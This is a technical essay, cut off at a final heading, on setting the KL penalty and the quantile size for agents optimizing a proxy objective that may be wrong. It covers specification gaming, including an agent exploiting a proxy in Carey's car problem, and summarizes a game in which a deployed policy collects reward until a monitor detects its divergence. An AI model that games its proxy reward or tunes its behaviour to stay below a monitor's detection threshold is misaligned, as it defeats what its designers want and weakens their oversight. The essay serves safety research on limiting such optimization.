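# Setting the KL penalty and the quantile size from how wrong the proxy objective may be

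## The proxy, the base distribution and the two settings to be chosen

An agent that acts on someone else's behalf needs a score to work towards, and designers can rarely write down a score that captures everything they want. They supply a stand-in: the points in a game, a measurable quantity such as cost per order, or the output of a model trained to predict human approval. This stand-in is the proxy objective, U. The true objective, V, is what the designer wants, and the designer knows it only imperfectly. The gap between the two on an action a is the reward error,

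Δ(a) = U(a) − V(a),

which is positive when the proxy overrates the action.

Two methods let an agent use the proxy U while limiting how hard it optimizes it. Both start from a base distribution over actions that the designer already has reason to trust, such as a record of what competent people do, and limit how far the agent departs from it. A KL penalty subtracts λ from the agent's score for each unit of KL divergence from the base distribution. Quantilization has the agent pick at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution. The designer must choose λ or q, which determines how hard the agent optimizes. A large value wastes most of the proxy's value if the proxy is nearly right, while a small value can be ruinous if the proxy is badly wrong.

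### Proxy errors and the base distribution

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, altered a standard test problem in which a car sits between two hills. The original game subtracts one point per time step, so the best way to score well is to reach the finish line quickly. Carey kept that score as V and trained the agent on a proxy U, its rightward displacement at each step. The agent stayed on the right-hand hill, where each step added to U and subtracted from V, and did not go to the finish line.

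The general pattern, in which a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize for it, is called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, separates several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most here. The first is regression to the mean. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays worse than the general trend between height and ability would suggest. The second, more dangerous mechanism is that strong optimization can move the agent outside the range in which U and V were correlated, and there may be no warning of this under weak optimization.

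The base distribution, γ, covers the actions in which the designer has some trust. In Carey's car problem it came from 901 runs that the experimenter drove by hand. In language-model training it is a reference model, usually the model before optimization began. Trusting γ only requires believing that actions sampled from it have a small reward error on average. The designer doesn't need to estimate the error on any particular action.

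The usual measure of how far a policy π (the agent's own distribution over actions) has moved from γ is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(π‖γ) = Σₐ π(a) · ln[π(a)/γ(a)],

the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under π. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Take a purchasing agent with two suppliers, and suppose that human buyers go to the usual supplier 90% of the time and to a new one 10% of the time. An agent that splits its orders evenly is 0.51 nats from that base. The measure is not symmetric: swap the two distributions and the answer is 0.37. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, and it is infinite when π gives any probability to an action that γ rules out entirely.

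### The two rules

The KL rule chooses the policy that maximizes

E_π[U] − λ · KL(π‖γ),

where E_π[U] is the average proxy score under π and λ, the KL coefficient, is a number of proxy points per nat. The solution has a simple form:

π*(a) = γ(a) · exp(U(a)/λ) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The agent keeps the base distribution but tilts it towards high scores. An action that scores λ points more than another gains a factor of e, about 2.7, in relative odds. Suppose the proxy gives the usual supplier 2 points and the new one 3. At λ = 1 the new supplier's share of the orders goes from 10% to 23%, and at λ = 0.25 it goes to 86%.

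Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows how little the proof needs. Write out the divergence of any policy π from π*, rearrange, and the objective becomes

E_π[U] − λ · KL(π‖γ) = λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the maximizer. This requires only that Z be finite, which holds whenever the proxy has an upper bound but can fail when its high scores have a heavy tail under γ.

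Several fields arrived at this formula separately. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived it by asking how a decision-maker should act when computation is costly, with no mention of faulty objectives. In language-model training, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the same objective covers rewards learned from human preferences and rewards that a program can verify. The algorithms that laboratories run only approximate it. Notation for the penalty coefficient varies. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses λ, as here, Dymetman uses β, and Ortega and Braun use 1/β, so a large β in their work means a light penalty.

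Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* summarizes it, the agent ranks the actions in γ by expected score and picks one at random from the top n per cent. Carey's formal version gives an action that straddles the cutoff whatever probability is left over. With the two suppliers and q = 0.5, the new supplier fills the first 10 points of the top 50, so it gets 20% of the orders and the usual one gets 80%. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Taylor's guarantee follows from this cap, and it limits the average hidden cost to at most 1/q times the average under γ.

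The two rules agree at the extremes of their settings. As λ goes to 0, the penalty for departing from γ vanishes, and the KL rule picks the highest-scoring action among those to which γ gives nonzero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this restriction explicitly. A quantilizer picks the same action as q goes to 0. An infinite λ or a q of 1 returns γ unchanged, so the agent only imitates.

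Between those extremes, a quantilizer uses only the proxy's ranking of actions, so rescaling U changes nothing. The KL rule uses the size of the differences in U, so a λ of 0.1 has no meaning until someone specifies what one point of U represents.

### A running example

Suppose the proxy score U has a standard normal distribution under γ. The KL rule reweights actions by exp(U/λ), which raises the mean score from 0 to 1/λ and keeps the distribution normal with variance 1. The divergence from γ is 1/(2λ²). A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only actions that score above about 1.28, and their average score is about 1.755. Its divergence from γ is exactly ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, because each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely.

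| Setting | Average proxy score | KL from base (nats) | Largest factor by which an action becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | no limit |
| λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | no limit |
| λ = 0.57 | 1.75 | 1.54 | no limit |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | no limit |
| q = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 2 |
| q = 0.1 | 1.755 | 2.30 | 10 |
| q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 100 |

At λ = 0.57 the KL rule earns the same average score as the 0.1-quantilizer with a third less KL divergence from γ. Dymetman's identity also implies that no policy can reach a given average score with less divergence than a tilted one. The quantilizer diverges by 0.76 nats more, but it caps each action's probability at ten times its probability under γ. The KL rule has no such cap. At λ = 0.57 it makes every action that scores above 2.19 more than ten times as likely as under γ, and the agent picks such actions about a third of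 the time, compared with 1.4% under γ. The cap matters a great deal if a few very high-scoring actions are disastrous, but it isn't worth the extra divergence if the proxy's errors are small and spread evenly.

All these figures are for the proxy. How much of the 1.755 gain in U is also a gain in V depends entirely on Δ, and we have not yet assumed anything about Δ.

The scale problem arises here too. Recording the same proxy in units half as large raises its standard deviation under γ to 2, and with λ unchanged at 1, the agent then moves 2 nats from the base instead of half a nat. The change of units would not affect a quantilizer.

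### Choosing for the worst case

One way to handle an unreliable proxy is to put probabilities on the possible true objectives and correct U accordingly. *Embedded Agency* gives an example where this works well. Let the true value be normal with variance 1, and let the proxy equal the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. A proxy score of 11 then means a true value of either 1 or 21, and since 21 is extremely unlikely, the true value is almost certainly 1. But the correction is often too hard to compute, and it is only as good as the prior behind it. The survey also doubts that any prior could account for the flaws in proposals optimized to look good under that same prior.

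The alternative is to specify which true objectives V are possible without assigning probabilities to them. These objectives form the ambiguity set, and the set's radius determines its size. A maxmin choice is the policy with the best worst-case result over the set.

In the two-supplier example, the usual supplier has a proxy score of 2 and the new one has 3. Leaving the base distribution aside, suppose the designer believes that the proxy may overrate one supplier by up to e points, but not both, and cannot say which. Always buying from the new supplier guarantees 3 − e, and always buying from the usual one guarantees 2 − e. Tossing a coin guarantees 2.5 − e/2 on average, because the error can affect only half the orders. With e = 0.5, the new supplier is the maxmin choice, at 2.5 against 2.25 for the coin toss. With e = 2, the coin toss is the maxmin choice, at 1.5 against 1 for the new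 supplier. The coin toss becomes the better choice once e exceeds 1.

The radius therefore determines the policy, but it can't be computed from the proxy scores. The example also shows why a cautious agent might randomize, as both of the rules above do, because an error that is fixed before the agent draws an option at random can't depend on which option is drawn.

Carey, who states the whole problem in maxmin form, observes that no strategy guarantees anything if the ambiguity set contains every hidden reward. He therefore includes only hidden rewards whose average under the demonstrations is at least −k. Quantilization's worst-case guarantee also requires an upper limit on the hidden reward of any single action. Without that limit, a huge positive hidden reward on one action could offset a huge negative one on another and keep the average above −k. If hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large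 in both directions, only plain imitation of the demonstrations guarantees anything. For the KL rule, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the penalty amounts to a game against an imagined opponent who alters the rewards within a limited set.

Another reason to prefer a penalty to an explicit search for the worst case is that it is faster to compute. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, evaluated the same policy both ways on a maze of 25 squares. Both methods gave the same answer, but the search took 54.8 seconds and the penalized calculation took 0.02 seconds.

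### What would fix λ or q, and three things called a radius

In practice people tend to choose λ and q by trying several values. Carey ran quantilizers with q from 0.5 down to 0.01 and compared the scores, which is possible only when the experimenter can observe V. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the proxy's average error under γ or settle on an acceptable risk. It also warns that stronger optimization can seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly all at once. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents acting over many steps, takes the cutoff as given and leaves open whether an agent could find it on its own.

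The question is which fact about the proxy's errors would determine the setting, and whether anyone can learn that fact without already knowing V. Derman and colleagues describe the size of an uncertainty set as either the designer's level of uncertainty or the degree of robustness the designer wants. These differ because evidence can inform how uncertain the designer should be about a proxy, while the desired robustness is a preference, which can justify any λ.

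The word "radius" makes matters worse, because the literature attaches it, or something very like it, to three separate quantities.

The question is about the size of the set of reward errors, which is measured in proxy points, like e in the supplier example. In the simplest case, described by Derman and colleagues, the reward function can vary within a ball around the given one, and a policy's worst-case value is its ordinary value minus a penalty whose coefficient equals the ball's radius. Their ball uses an ordinary distance between reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the set behind a KL penalty has a different shape, so the ball's radius can't be used directly as λ.

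The distance the policy may move from γ, in nats, is better called a KL budget. Ortega and Braun also read their rule as maximizing expected gain subject to a limit on relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. In the running example, a budget of ε nats corresponds to λ = 1/√(2ε), so a budget of 2 nats gives λ = 0.5. A designer can set the budget and check afterwards that the policy stayed within it, but a policy within 2 nats of γ may still be exploiting a large error in U.

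The radius may also measure how far the real probabilities of events can lie from the ones the agent assumes. Robust macroeconomics sizes its sets of models this way, as does distributionally robust optimization, which looks for decisions that perform well under every probability distribution near an estimated one. Derman and colleagues find that a penalty on the policy alone protects only against errors in the reward, and that errors in the assumed dynamics call for a further penalty, which has its own radius and grows with the size of the value function.

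This distance can also be measured in nats, so it is easily confused with a KL budget. Suppose a forecaster's model says that some quantity is standard normal, when its mean is really 0.2. The model and the truth are 0.02 nats apart on a single observation and 2 nats apart on a hundred independent ones. The agent in the running example also moves 2 nats from the base distribution at λ = 0.5, but that figure describes the agent's own behaviour, while the forecaster's measures how easily a hundred observations would show that the model is wrong.

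## What the KL coefficient says about reward errors

Subtracting λ · KL(π‖γ) from the average proxy score gives exactly the same result as subtracting the worst average error within a particular ambiguity set, whose size depends only on λ. Choosing λ therefore means making an assumption about the proxy's errors, Δ, even if unintentionally.

### From the penalty to a set of errors

The set contains every reward error Δ that satisfies

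E_γ[exp(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1.

A reward error belongs to the set if the average of exp(error/λ), over actions drawn from the base distribution γ, is at most 1. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the largest average error any member of the set can have under a policy π is exactly λ · KL(π‖γ).

Dymetman's identity gives a short proof if Δ takes the place of U. Write M for E_γ[exp(Δ/λ)], and let γ_Δ be the base distribution tilted towards actions with large errors, so that γ_Δ(a) = γ(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) / M. Then

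E_π[Δ] = λ · KL(π‖γ) + λ · ln M − λ · KL(π‖γ_Δ).

If Δ belongs to the set, M is at most 1 and its logarithm is zero or negative. The last term can only lower the total, because a KL divergence is never negative. So E_π[Δ] is at most λ · KL(π‖γ). The two sides are equal only if M = 1 and γ_Δ = π, which requires

Δ(a) = λ · ln[π(a)/γ(a)].

This error belongs to the set, since the average of π(a)/γ(a) under γ is 1. It is positive on actions the policy makes more likely and negative on those it makes less likely. Because V = U − Δ, the lowest average true value over the set is E_π[U] − λ · KL(π‖γ). The KL rule maximizes this quantity, so it is a maxmin choice.

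In the two-supplier example, the new supplier's share of the orders rises from 10% to 23% at λ = 1. In the worst case, the proxy overrates the new supplier by 0.84 points and underrates the usual one by 0.16, so the agent's true average score is 2.16 instead of the 2.23 measured by the proxy. At λ = 0.25 the worst-case average is higher, at 2.46, but this doesn't make the lighter penalty safer, because the increase comes only from assuming smaller errors.

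Several people found parts of this result before Brekelmans and colleagues assembled it. It rests on a variational formula for KL divergence, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces to Kullback in the finite case and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, used the same kind of duality to turn a one-step decision into a game. The agent picks a policy, then an imagined opponent subtracts an amount from each action's reward and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount divided by λ. The opponent's best choice is to subtract λ · ln[π(a)/γ(a)] plus a constant, λ · ln λ, which doesn't affect what the agent should do. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the game to decisions over many steps and to any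 concave objective. Brekelmans and colleagues replaced the opponent's penalty with a limit, which makes it possible to check whether a given error is inside the set.

This set contains exactly the errors that the penalty covers on every policy. This follows from the dual of the variational formula, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states together with the formula. Over all policies, the largest value of E_π[Δ] − λ · KL(π‖γ) is λ · ln E_γ[exp(Δ/λ)]. For any error outside the set, this value is positive, so E_π[Δ] exceeds the penalty for some policy.

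An earlier paper, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman et al., 2021), works in the opposite direction, deriving a penalty from a chosen set of rewards. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the set that corresponds to a KL penalty in that approach limits the error on each action separately, and the limits depend on the policy. Both approaches give the same worst case for any single policy. But a designer who wants to write down beliefs about the proxy before the agent starts optimizing needs a set that doesn't depend on the policy.

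### λ is a number of proxy points

The test divides the error by λ, so if an error Δ passes at λ = 1, then 3Δ passes at λ = 3. The set of errors that pass at any λ is the set for λ = 1 with every error multiplied by λ. The same division appears in the result of Husain and colleagues, where the opponent's penalty depends on the change in reward divided by the coefficient.

So λ is a scale for errors, in the proxy's units. A designer who multiplies the reward by 10 also multiplies its errors by 10, and must multiply λ by 10 to keep the same assumption. When the running example's proxy was recorded in units half as large, raising λ to 2 would have kept the agent half a nat from γ.

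Raising λ can add errors to the set but never removes any. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) lists the standard fact that, for any random variable X, the quantity (1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)] increases with β. Here β = 1/λ, so a larger λ means a smaller β, which makes the test easier to satisfy.

The right λ depends on how accurate the proxy is. Dividing every proxy by its standard deviation under γ puts them in the same units, but two proxies with a standard deviation of 1 can still differ a great deal in accuracy. The λ that suits a proxy with typical errors of 0.1 points will be far too small for one with typical errors of 0.8.

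### Which errors the set contains

The condition on the exponential average has two consequences that are easier to picture.

The test can be met only if E_γ[Δ] ≤ 0, so the proxy must not overrate the base distribution's actions on average. This is because the exponential function curves upwards, which makes the average of exp(Δ/λ) at least exp of the average of Δ/λ. If the average error is exactly zero, the test is met only when there is no error at all. So a proxy that overrates some actions must underrate others by more than enough to balance them.

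The other limits how common large errors can be. If the proxy overrates a share p of the base distribution's actions by D points or more, those actions alone contribute at least p · exp(D/λ) to the average, so p can't exceed exp(−D/λ).

| Size of error, D | Highest base frequency at λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 61% | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 2 points | 37% | 14% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
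| 4 points | 14% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1 in 9 million |

These are upper limits, and an error that reached one would leave no room for anything else in the average. Errors at a tenth of the limit are more realistic, and the proxy must then underrate the remaining actions by about 0.1λ to compensate. At half the limit, it must underrate them by about 0.7λ.

What if the proxy doesn't underrate anything? Suppose it overrates the new supplier by 0.5 points and gets the usual one right. At λ = 1 the exponential average is 1.065, so this error fails the test, but not by much. Define the allowance

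m(λ) = λ · ln E_γ[exp(Δ/λ)],

which is 0.063 points here. The identity above shows that for any error with a finite allowance,

E_π[Δ] ≤ λ · KL(π‖γ) + m(λ).

Subtracting the allowance therefore makes the guarantee valid again, at 2.10 points in this case. The agent's policy stays the same, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which actions it prefers. The important distinction is whether an error has a finite allowance at the chosen λ.

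The base distribution γ affects which reward errors a given λ covers, even when γ is uniform. Many reinforcement-learning methods give the agent a bonus for randomness (the entropy of its policy) instead of penalizing divergence from γ. With γ uniform, the two methods give the same policy, but Brekelmans and colleagues point out that they correspond to different sets of reward errors. The entropy version drops γ from the test and requires the plain sum of exp(Δ/λ) over all actions to be at most 1. With four actions, the proxy must underrate them by at least 1.39λ on average. A perfectly accurate proxy therefore fails the test, and the required underrating grows with λ. Earlier work used the entropy version and reached the odd conclusion that more regularization could make a policy less robust, which no longer follows when γ is included.

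### Why the worst case looks the same at every λ

At the optimum, π*(a)/γ(a) equals exp(U(a)/λ)/Z, so the worst error is

Δ(a) = U(a) − λ · ln Z.

Subtracting this from the proxy score gives every action the same true value, λ · ln Z. At λ = 1 both suppliers are worth 2.16 points in the worst case, and at λ = 0.25 both are worth 2.46. Ortega and Lee proved this equality for a single decision and connected it to Nash equilibria, in which a player who randomizes is indifferent between the options in the mix.

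Brekelmans and colleagues extended the result to sequential decisions. They trained agents on a small grid where collecting a pill earned 5 points and stepping in water lost 1 point. In the square next to the pill, the worst-case error lowered the reward for moving towards the pill and raised it for moving towards the water, so that all moves were equally good once later rewards were counted.

This is a strange scenario to plan for, because every distinction the proxy makes between actions is wrong. That is true whether λ is 0.01 or 10, and λ changes only the level of reward that all actions share. In the running example, that level is 1/(2λ) and the average proxy score is 1/λ, so the rule guarantees half of the apparent gain for any λ.

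Indifference holds for every λ, so it doesn't help in choosing one, but it is useful for checking the optimizer. Brekelmans and colleagues found that it failed for a policy that was not optimal for its λ, and used it to confirm that their grid agents had finished learning.

### λ as the price of a nat

For a designer who sets a KL budget instead of a penalty, λ is the Lagrange multiplier on that budget: the rate at which the best achievable score would rise if the budget grew slightly. In the running example the best score with ε nats is √(2ε), and its slope at 2 nats is 0.5 points per nat, which is λ. (Robust macroeconomists distinguish a multiplier from a constraint in the same way, for sets of models.)

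The slope depends on the task, so a single λ produces different budgets on different tasks. Consider a proxy that gives 1 point to actions that pass some test and 0 to the rest, with λ fixed at 0.25:

| Share of base actions that pass | Share after optimization | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.58 |
| 1% | 36% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.16 |

The second row is the two-supplier problem, whose scores also differ by one point. In the easy task, the agent would have nothing more to gain once it passed every time, which would take it only 0.69 nats from γ. In the hardest task, passing actions are so rare that the KL penalty for reaching them outweighs the one-point reward. With the normal proxy of the running example, the same λ moves the agent 8 nats from γ.

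Whether to fix λ or the KL divergence across tasks depends on how the proxy's errors vary. If the errors are about the same size in points on every task, λ should stay fixed and the divergence should vary. If they grow in proportion to the spread of the proxy's scores, λ should grow in proportion too. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation τ, the divergence is τ²/(2λ²), so making λ proportional to τ gives the same divergence on every task. A fixed KL budget therefore suits a designer who believes that errors scale with the spread of the scores, though designers rarely give that reason.

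Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, derive a specific value for the KL coefficient. They want an alternative to trial and error, and they object that methods that adjust the coefficient to reach a KL target still require someone to choose the target. In their game, an agent deploys a policy in place of the reference model and collects reward until a monitor detects the change by running a statistical test on the outputs, with a fixed false-alarm rate. The expected time until detection is roughly inversely proportional to the KL divergence, so the agent does best by maximizing average reward per nat. The solution is a KL-penalized policy whose coefficient equals the maximum reward per nat, which they call "the shadow price of distinguishability".

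The reference model's average reward has to be negative, since otherwise the agent could leave the model unchanged and collect reward forever. Harris and colleagues suggest subtracting c₀, the smallest improvement that would make a change worthwhile, from the reward. In the running example this gives λ = 1/(2c₀), so a threshold of 1 point means λ = 0.5 and a threshold of half a point means λ = 1. The designer then chooses c₀ instead of λ. By their account, λ otherwise depends only on the reward function, the prompts and the reference model. Two proxies with identical scores but very different errors would therefore get the same λ, so the method can't protect against a faulty reward, though it may help preserve the model's existing abilities.

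### Three assumptions about the errors, worked through

To get λ from the errors, a designer has to say something about their distribution under γ. The running example shows how much the answer depends on what they say. Without errors, the KL rule's objective is worth 1/(2λ) there, so the guaranteed true value is

1/(2λ) − m(λ),

and the best λ is the one that makes this largest.

**Errors with thin tails.** Suppose the errors average zero under γ and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that ln E_γ[exp(tΔ)] is at most σ²t²/2 for every t. Their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The allowance is then at most σ²/(2λ). For a fixed policy, the sum λ · KL + σ²/(2λ) is smallest at λ = σ/√(2 · KL), which gives

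E_π[Δ] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π‖γ)).

*From Generalisation Error to Transportation-cost Inequalities and Back* (2022) states this bound for any zero-mean sub-Gaussian variable. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a general version, in which any limit on exponential averages gives a limit on how far the mean can shift.

The best proxy score within a given divergence is √(2 · KL), so the guaranteed value is (1 − σ) · √(2 · KL). If σ is below 1, this grows without limit, and the agent should optimize as hard as it can. If σ is above 1, any move away from γ lowers the guarantee, so the agent should stay there. No λ in between is ever best, because in the worst case, Δ = σU, the true value is (1 − σ) · U, which either always rises with the proxy or always falls with it.

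A rule that switches from full optimization at σ = 0.99 to pure imitation at σ = 1.01 is not much use. It also depends on the errors staying thin-tailed where nobody has observed them. An agent that pushes the average score to 10 takes half of its actions from a region that γ would sample less than once in 10²³ draws.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because the KL term counts all movement away from γ, including movement unrelated to the errors. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) derives the same square-root formula, with mutual information in place of KL divergence, for an analyst who looks at many noisy estimates and chooses which one to report. If the choice doesn't depend on the noise, there is no bias. Likewise, if Δ is independent of U under γ, tilting towards high scores doesn't raise the average error, however many nats it takes.

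**Errors with exponential tails.** A sub-gamma variable has a second parameter c, which controls how slowly its largest values thin out. The condition becomes ln E_γ[exp(tΔ)] ≤ σ²t²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) gives the inverse function that turns this into a cost:

E_π[Δ] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π‖γ)) + c · KL(π‖γ).

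The parameters σ and c limit how large a rare error can be. If a policy picks only the actions with errors above some size D, and those actions have base frequency p, its KL divergence from γ is ln(1/p) nats, so D is at most σ · √(2 · ln(1/p)) + c · ln(1/p). With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.25, an error that occurs once in a thousand base actions can be no larger than about 3.6 points.

Now there is a sensible middle. A policy with average score s is s²/2 nats from γ, so its guaranteed value is (1 − σ) · s − c · s²/2. This is largest at s = (1 − σ)/c, and since s = 1/λ,

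λ = c/(1 − σ).

With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.25, λ is 0.5. The agent moves 2 nats and seems to gain 2 points, of which 1.5 could be error. The next table keeps c at 0.25 and varies σ.

| σ | Best λ | KL from base (nats) | Apparent gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
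| 1 or more | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling c doubles λ. The effect of σ, which measures the ordinary errors, grows as σ approaches 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases λ by half, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 multiplies λ by 2.5. A designer who worries only about rare disasters and sets λ equal to c will have it too low by a factor of 1/(1 − σ).

The designer can also assume directly that E_γ[exp(Δ/λ₀)] ≤ 1 for some λ₀. The proxy then overrates π by at most λ₀ · KL(π‖γ), so the best choice is λ = λ₀. This assumption matches the KL penalty exactly, but it rules out nonzero errors that average zero under γ. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for moving an eighth of a nat from γ is 0.06 points, while a zero-mean sub-Gaussian error with σ = 0.5 can make the proxy overrate π by 0.25 points. The two are equal at 2 nats, where each is 1 point, and beyond that the penalty is larger. A plain KL penalty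 is therefore too small for small departures from γ unless the proxy slightly underrates what γ normally does.

### Reading λ from measured errors

Suppose reviewers carefully score a sample of actions from γ and find that the proxy overrates 5% of them by more than 1 point and 0.25% by more than 2 points. If such errors keep getting about 20 times rarer with each further point, the proxy overrates a fraction exp(−3D) of actions by more than D points. This fraction falls by a factor of e every third of a point.

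The allowance is finite only if λ is above that third of a point. Just above it the allowance is enormous, so the best λ is somewhat higher. In the running example the guaranteed value peaks at about λ = 0.40:

| λ | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|
| 0.33 or less | none |
| 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| infinite (imitation) | −0.33 |

Imitation scores below zero because these errors average a third of a point under γ. Setting λ a quarter too high, at 0.50, loses 0.08 points, while setting it a fifth too low, at 0.32, leaves no guarantee. A designer who is unsure of the tail should therefore round λ up.

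The measurements support this calculation less well than they seem to. At λ = 0.40, about 13% of the exponential average comes from errors above 4 points, which under the assumed pattern occur once in roughly 160,000 base actions. A review of a few thousand actions would probably contain none of them. The designer has extended a line through two measured points beyond the review's data, and if the frequency of errors there falls more slowly than exponentially, the allowance is infinite at every λ.

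## Choosing the quantile size from a budget of hidden cost

To set λ, the designer needs an assumption about how quickly reward errors become rarer as they get larger. For quantilization, the designer can instead assume that the proxy never underrates an action, so every reward error Δ(a) is a cost the proxy misses, and that these hidden costs average at most k, the hidden-cost budget, over the base distribution γ. Because k limits only the average, many small hidden costs or a single huge one can use up the same budget.

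### Taylor's theorems

The cap of 1/q makes the proof of Taylor's guarantee one line long. For a quantilizer Q,

E_Q[Δ] = Σₐ Q(a) · Δ(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ γ(a) · Δ(a) ≤ k/q.

The first inequality holds only because no Δ(a) is negative. If human buyers miss an average of 0.02 points of cost per order, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour misses an average of at most 0.2, and we can calculate this bound without knowing which orders carry the cost.

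Taylor also proved, as MIRI reports, that quantilization is optimal among the strategies that keep costs this low. If a policy picks some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, and only that action has a hidden cost, the policy incurs more than 1/q times the base distribution's cost. So a policy that is safe against every possible hidden cost can't pick any action more than 1/q times as often as γ does. The highest-scoring policy under this cap is a quantilizer, which gives the top-scoring action its full allowance of γ(a)/q, then the next one, until the probabilities add up to one.

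The same reasoning gives the worst case for any policy π at all. The most damaging hidden cost sits entirely on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and the average true value is then

E_π[U] − k · maxₐ π(a)/γ(a).

The KL rule applies a penalty of λ per unit of the average log ratio, while this formula applies a penalty of k per unit of the largest ratio. In the running example, a KL-penalized agent has no guarantee against hidden costs because its ratio has no maximum.

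The two ambiguity sets differ most on rare errors. If the proxy overrates a share p of the base distribution's actions by D points or more, the budget requires D ≤ k/p, while the KL condition requires D ≤ λ · ln(1/p). The table uses k = 0.047, for which the best quantile size is 0.1, and λ = 0.57, which gives the same average proxy score.

| Share of base actions affected | Largest error at k = 0.047 | Largest error at λ = 0.57 |
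|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 47 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 470 | 5.2 |

A designer who fears that one action in ten thousand is ruinous needs the middle column. If the proxy is often wrong by a point or so, the right-hand column is more realistic, and a budget of 0.047 would be too strict.

### From k to q

The designer wants the q that maximizes the guaranteed value, E_Q[U] − k/q. Let A be the sum of γ(a) · U(a) over the actions in the top fraction q. The quantilizer's average score is A/q, so the guaranteed value is (A − k)/q.

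This is an average with a fixed charge. Raising q spreads k over more actions, but each further action scores less than those already included. An average rises as long as each newcomer is above it, so the designer should keep widening until the actions at the cutoff score exactly as much as the current guarantee. The guaranteed value at the best q therefore equals the cutoff score, t. Setting t = (A − k)/q and rearranging gives

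E_γ[(U − t)₊] = k,

where (U − t)₊ is the amount by which a score exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. In practice the designer scores a sample of base actions, lowers t until the average excess over it reaches k, and reads off q as the share of actions above t.

For the running example, where U is standard normal under γ:

| k | Best q | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden cost, k/q | Guaranteed value, t |
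|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.047 | 0.10 | 1.755 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.23 | −0.90 |

The table also shows what budget a choice of q implies. Someone who thinks q = 0.1 is the best choice for this proxy is in effect assuming a budget of about 0.047 points.

Underestimating k does more harm than overestimating it. If the designer assumes a budget of 0.047 and sets q = 0.1, but the true budget is 0.20, the guarantee is −0.25, whereas q = 0.31 would have guaranteed 0.49. If the designer assumes 0.20 and sets q = 0.31, but the true budget is 0.047, the guarantee is still 0.98, compared with a best possible 1.28. The designer should therefore round q up, as with λ.

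Rescaling U doesn't change how a quantilizer with a fixed q behaves, but the best q depends on the size of k relative to the spread of the scores, because k is measured in proxy points. With k fixed at 0.20, doubling the standard deviation of U lowers the best q from 0.31 to 0.18, because there is more to gain for the same possible loss. The best q also depends on the shape of the upper tail. If the share of base actions above a score falls by a factor of e with every s points, the average excess over any cutoff in that range is s · q, and the rule reduces to q = k/s.

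Imitation gives the best guarantee when the budget is at least as large as the gap between the average base score and the lowest one. No cutoff can then make the average excess as large as k, so the guarantee keeps rising until q = 1. In the two-supplier example the average score is 2.1 and the lowest is 2, so the critical budget is 0.1. At k = 0.05, always buying from the new supplier guarantees 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, against 2.05 for copying the human buyers. At k = 0.15 it guarantees 1.5, against 1.95. The best q jumps from 0.1 to 1 as k passes 0.1. A pass-or-fail proxy has the same jump at a budget equal to the pass rate, so optimizing on a task that humans pass once in a thousand tries is justified only if their attempts incur less than a thousandth of a point of hidden cost on average.

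### If the proxy can also underrate

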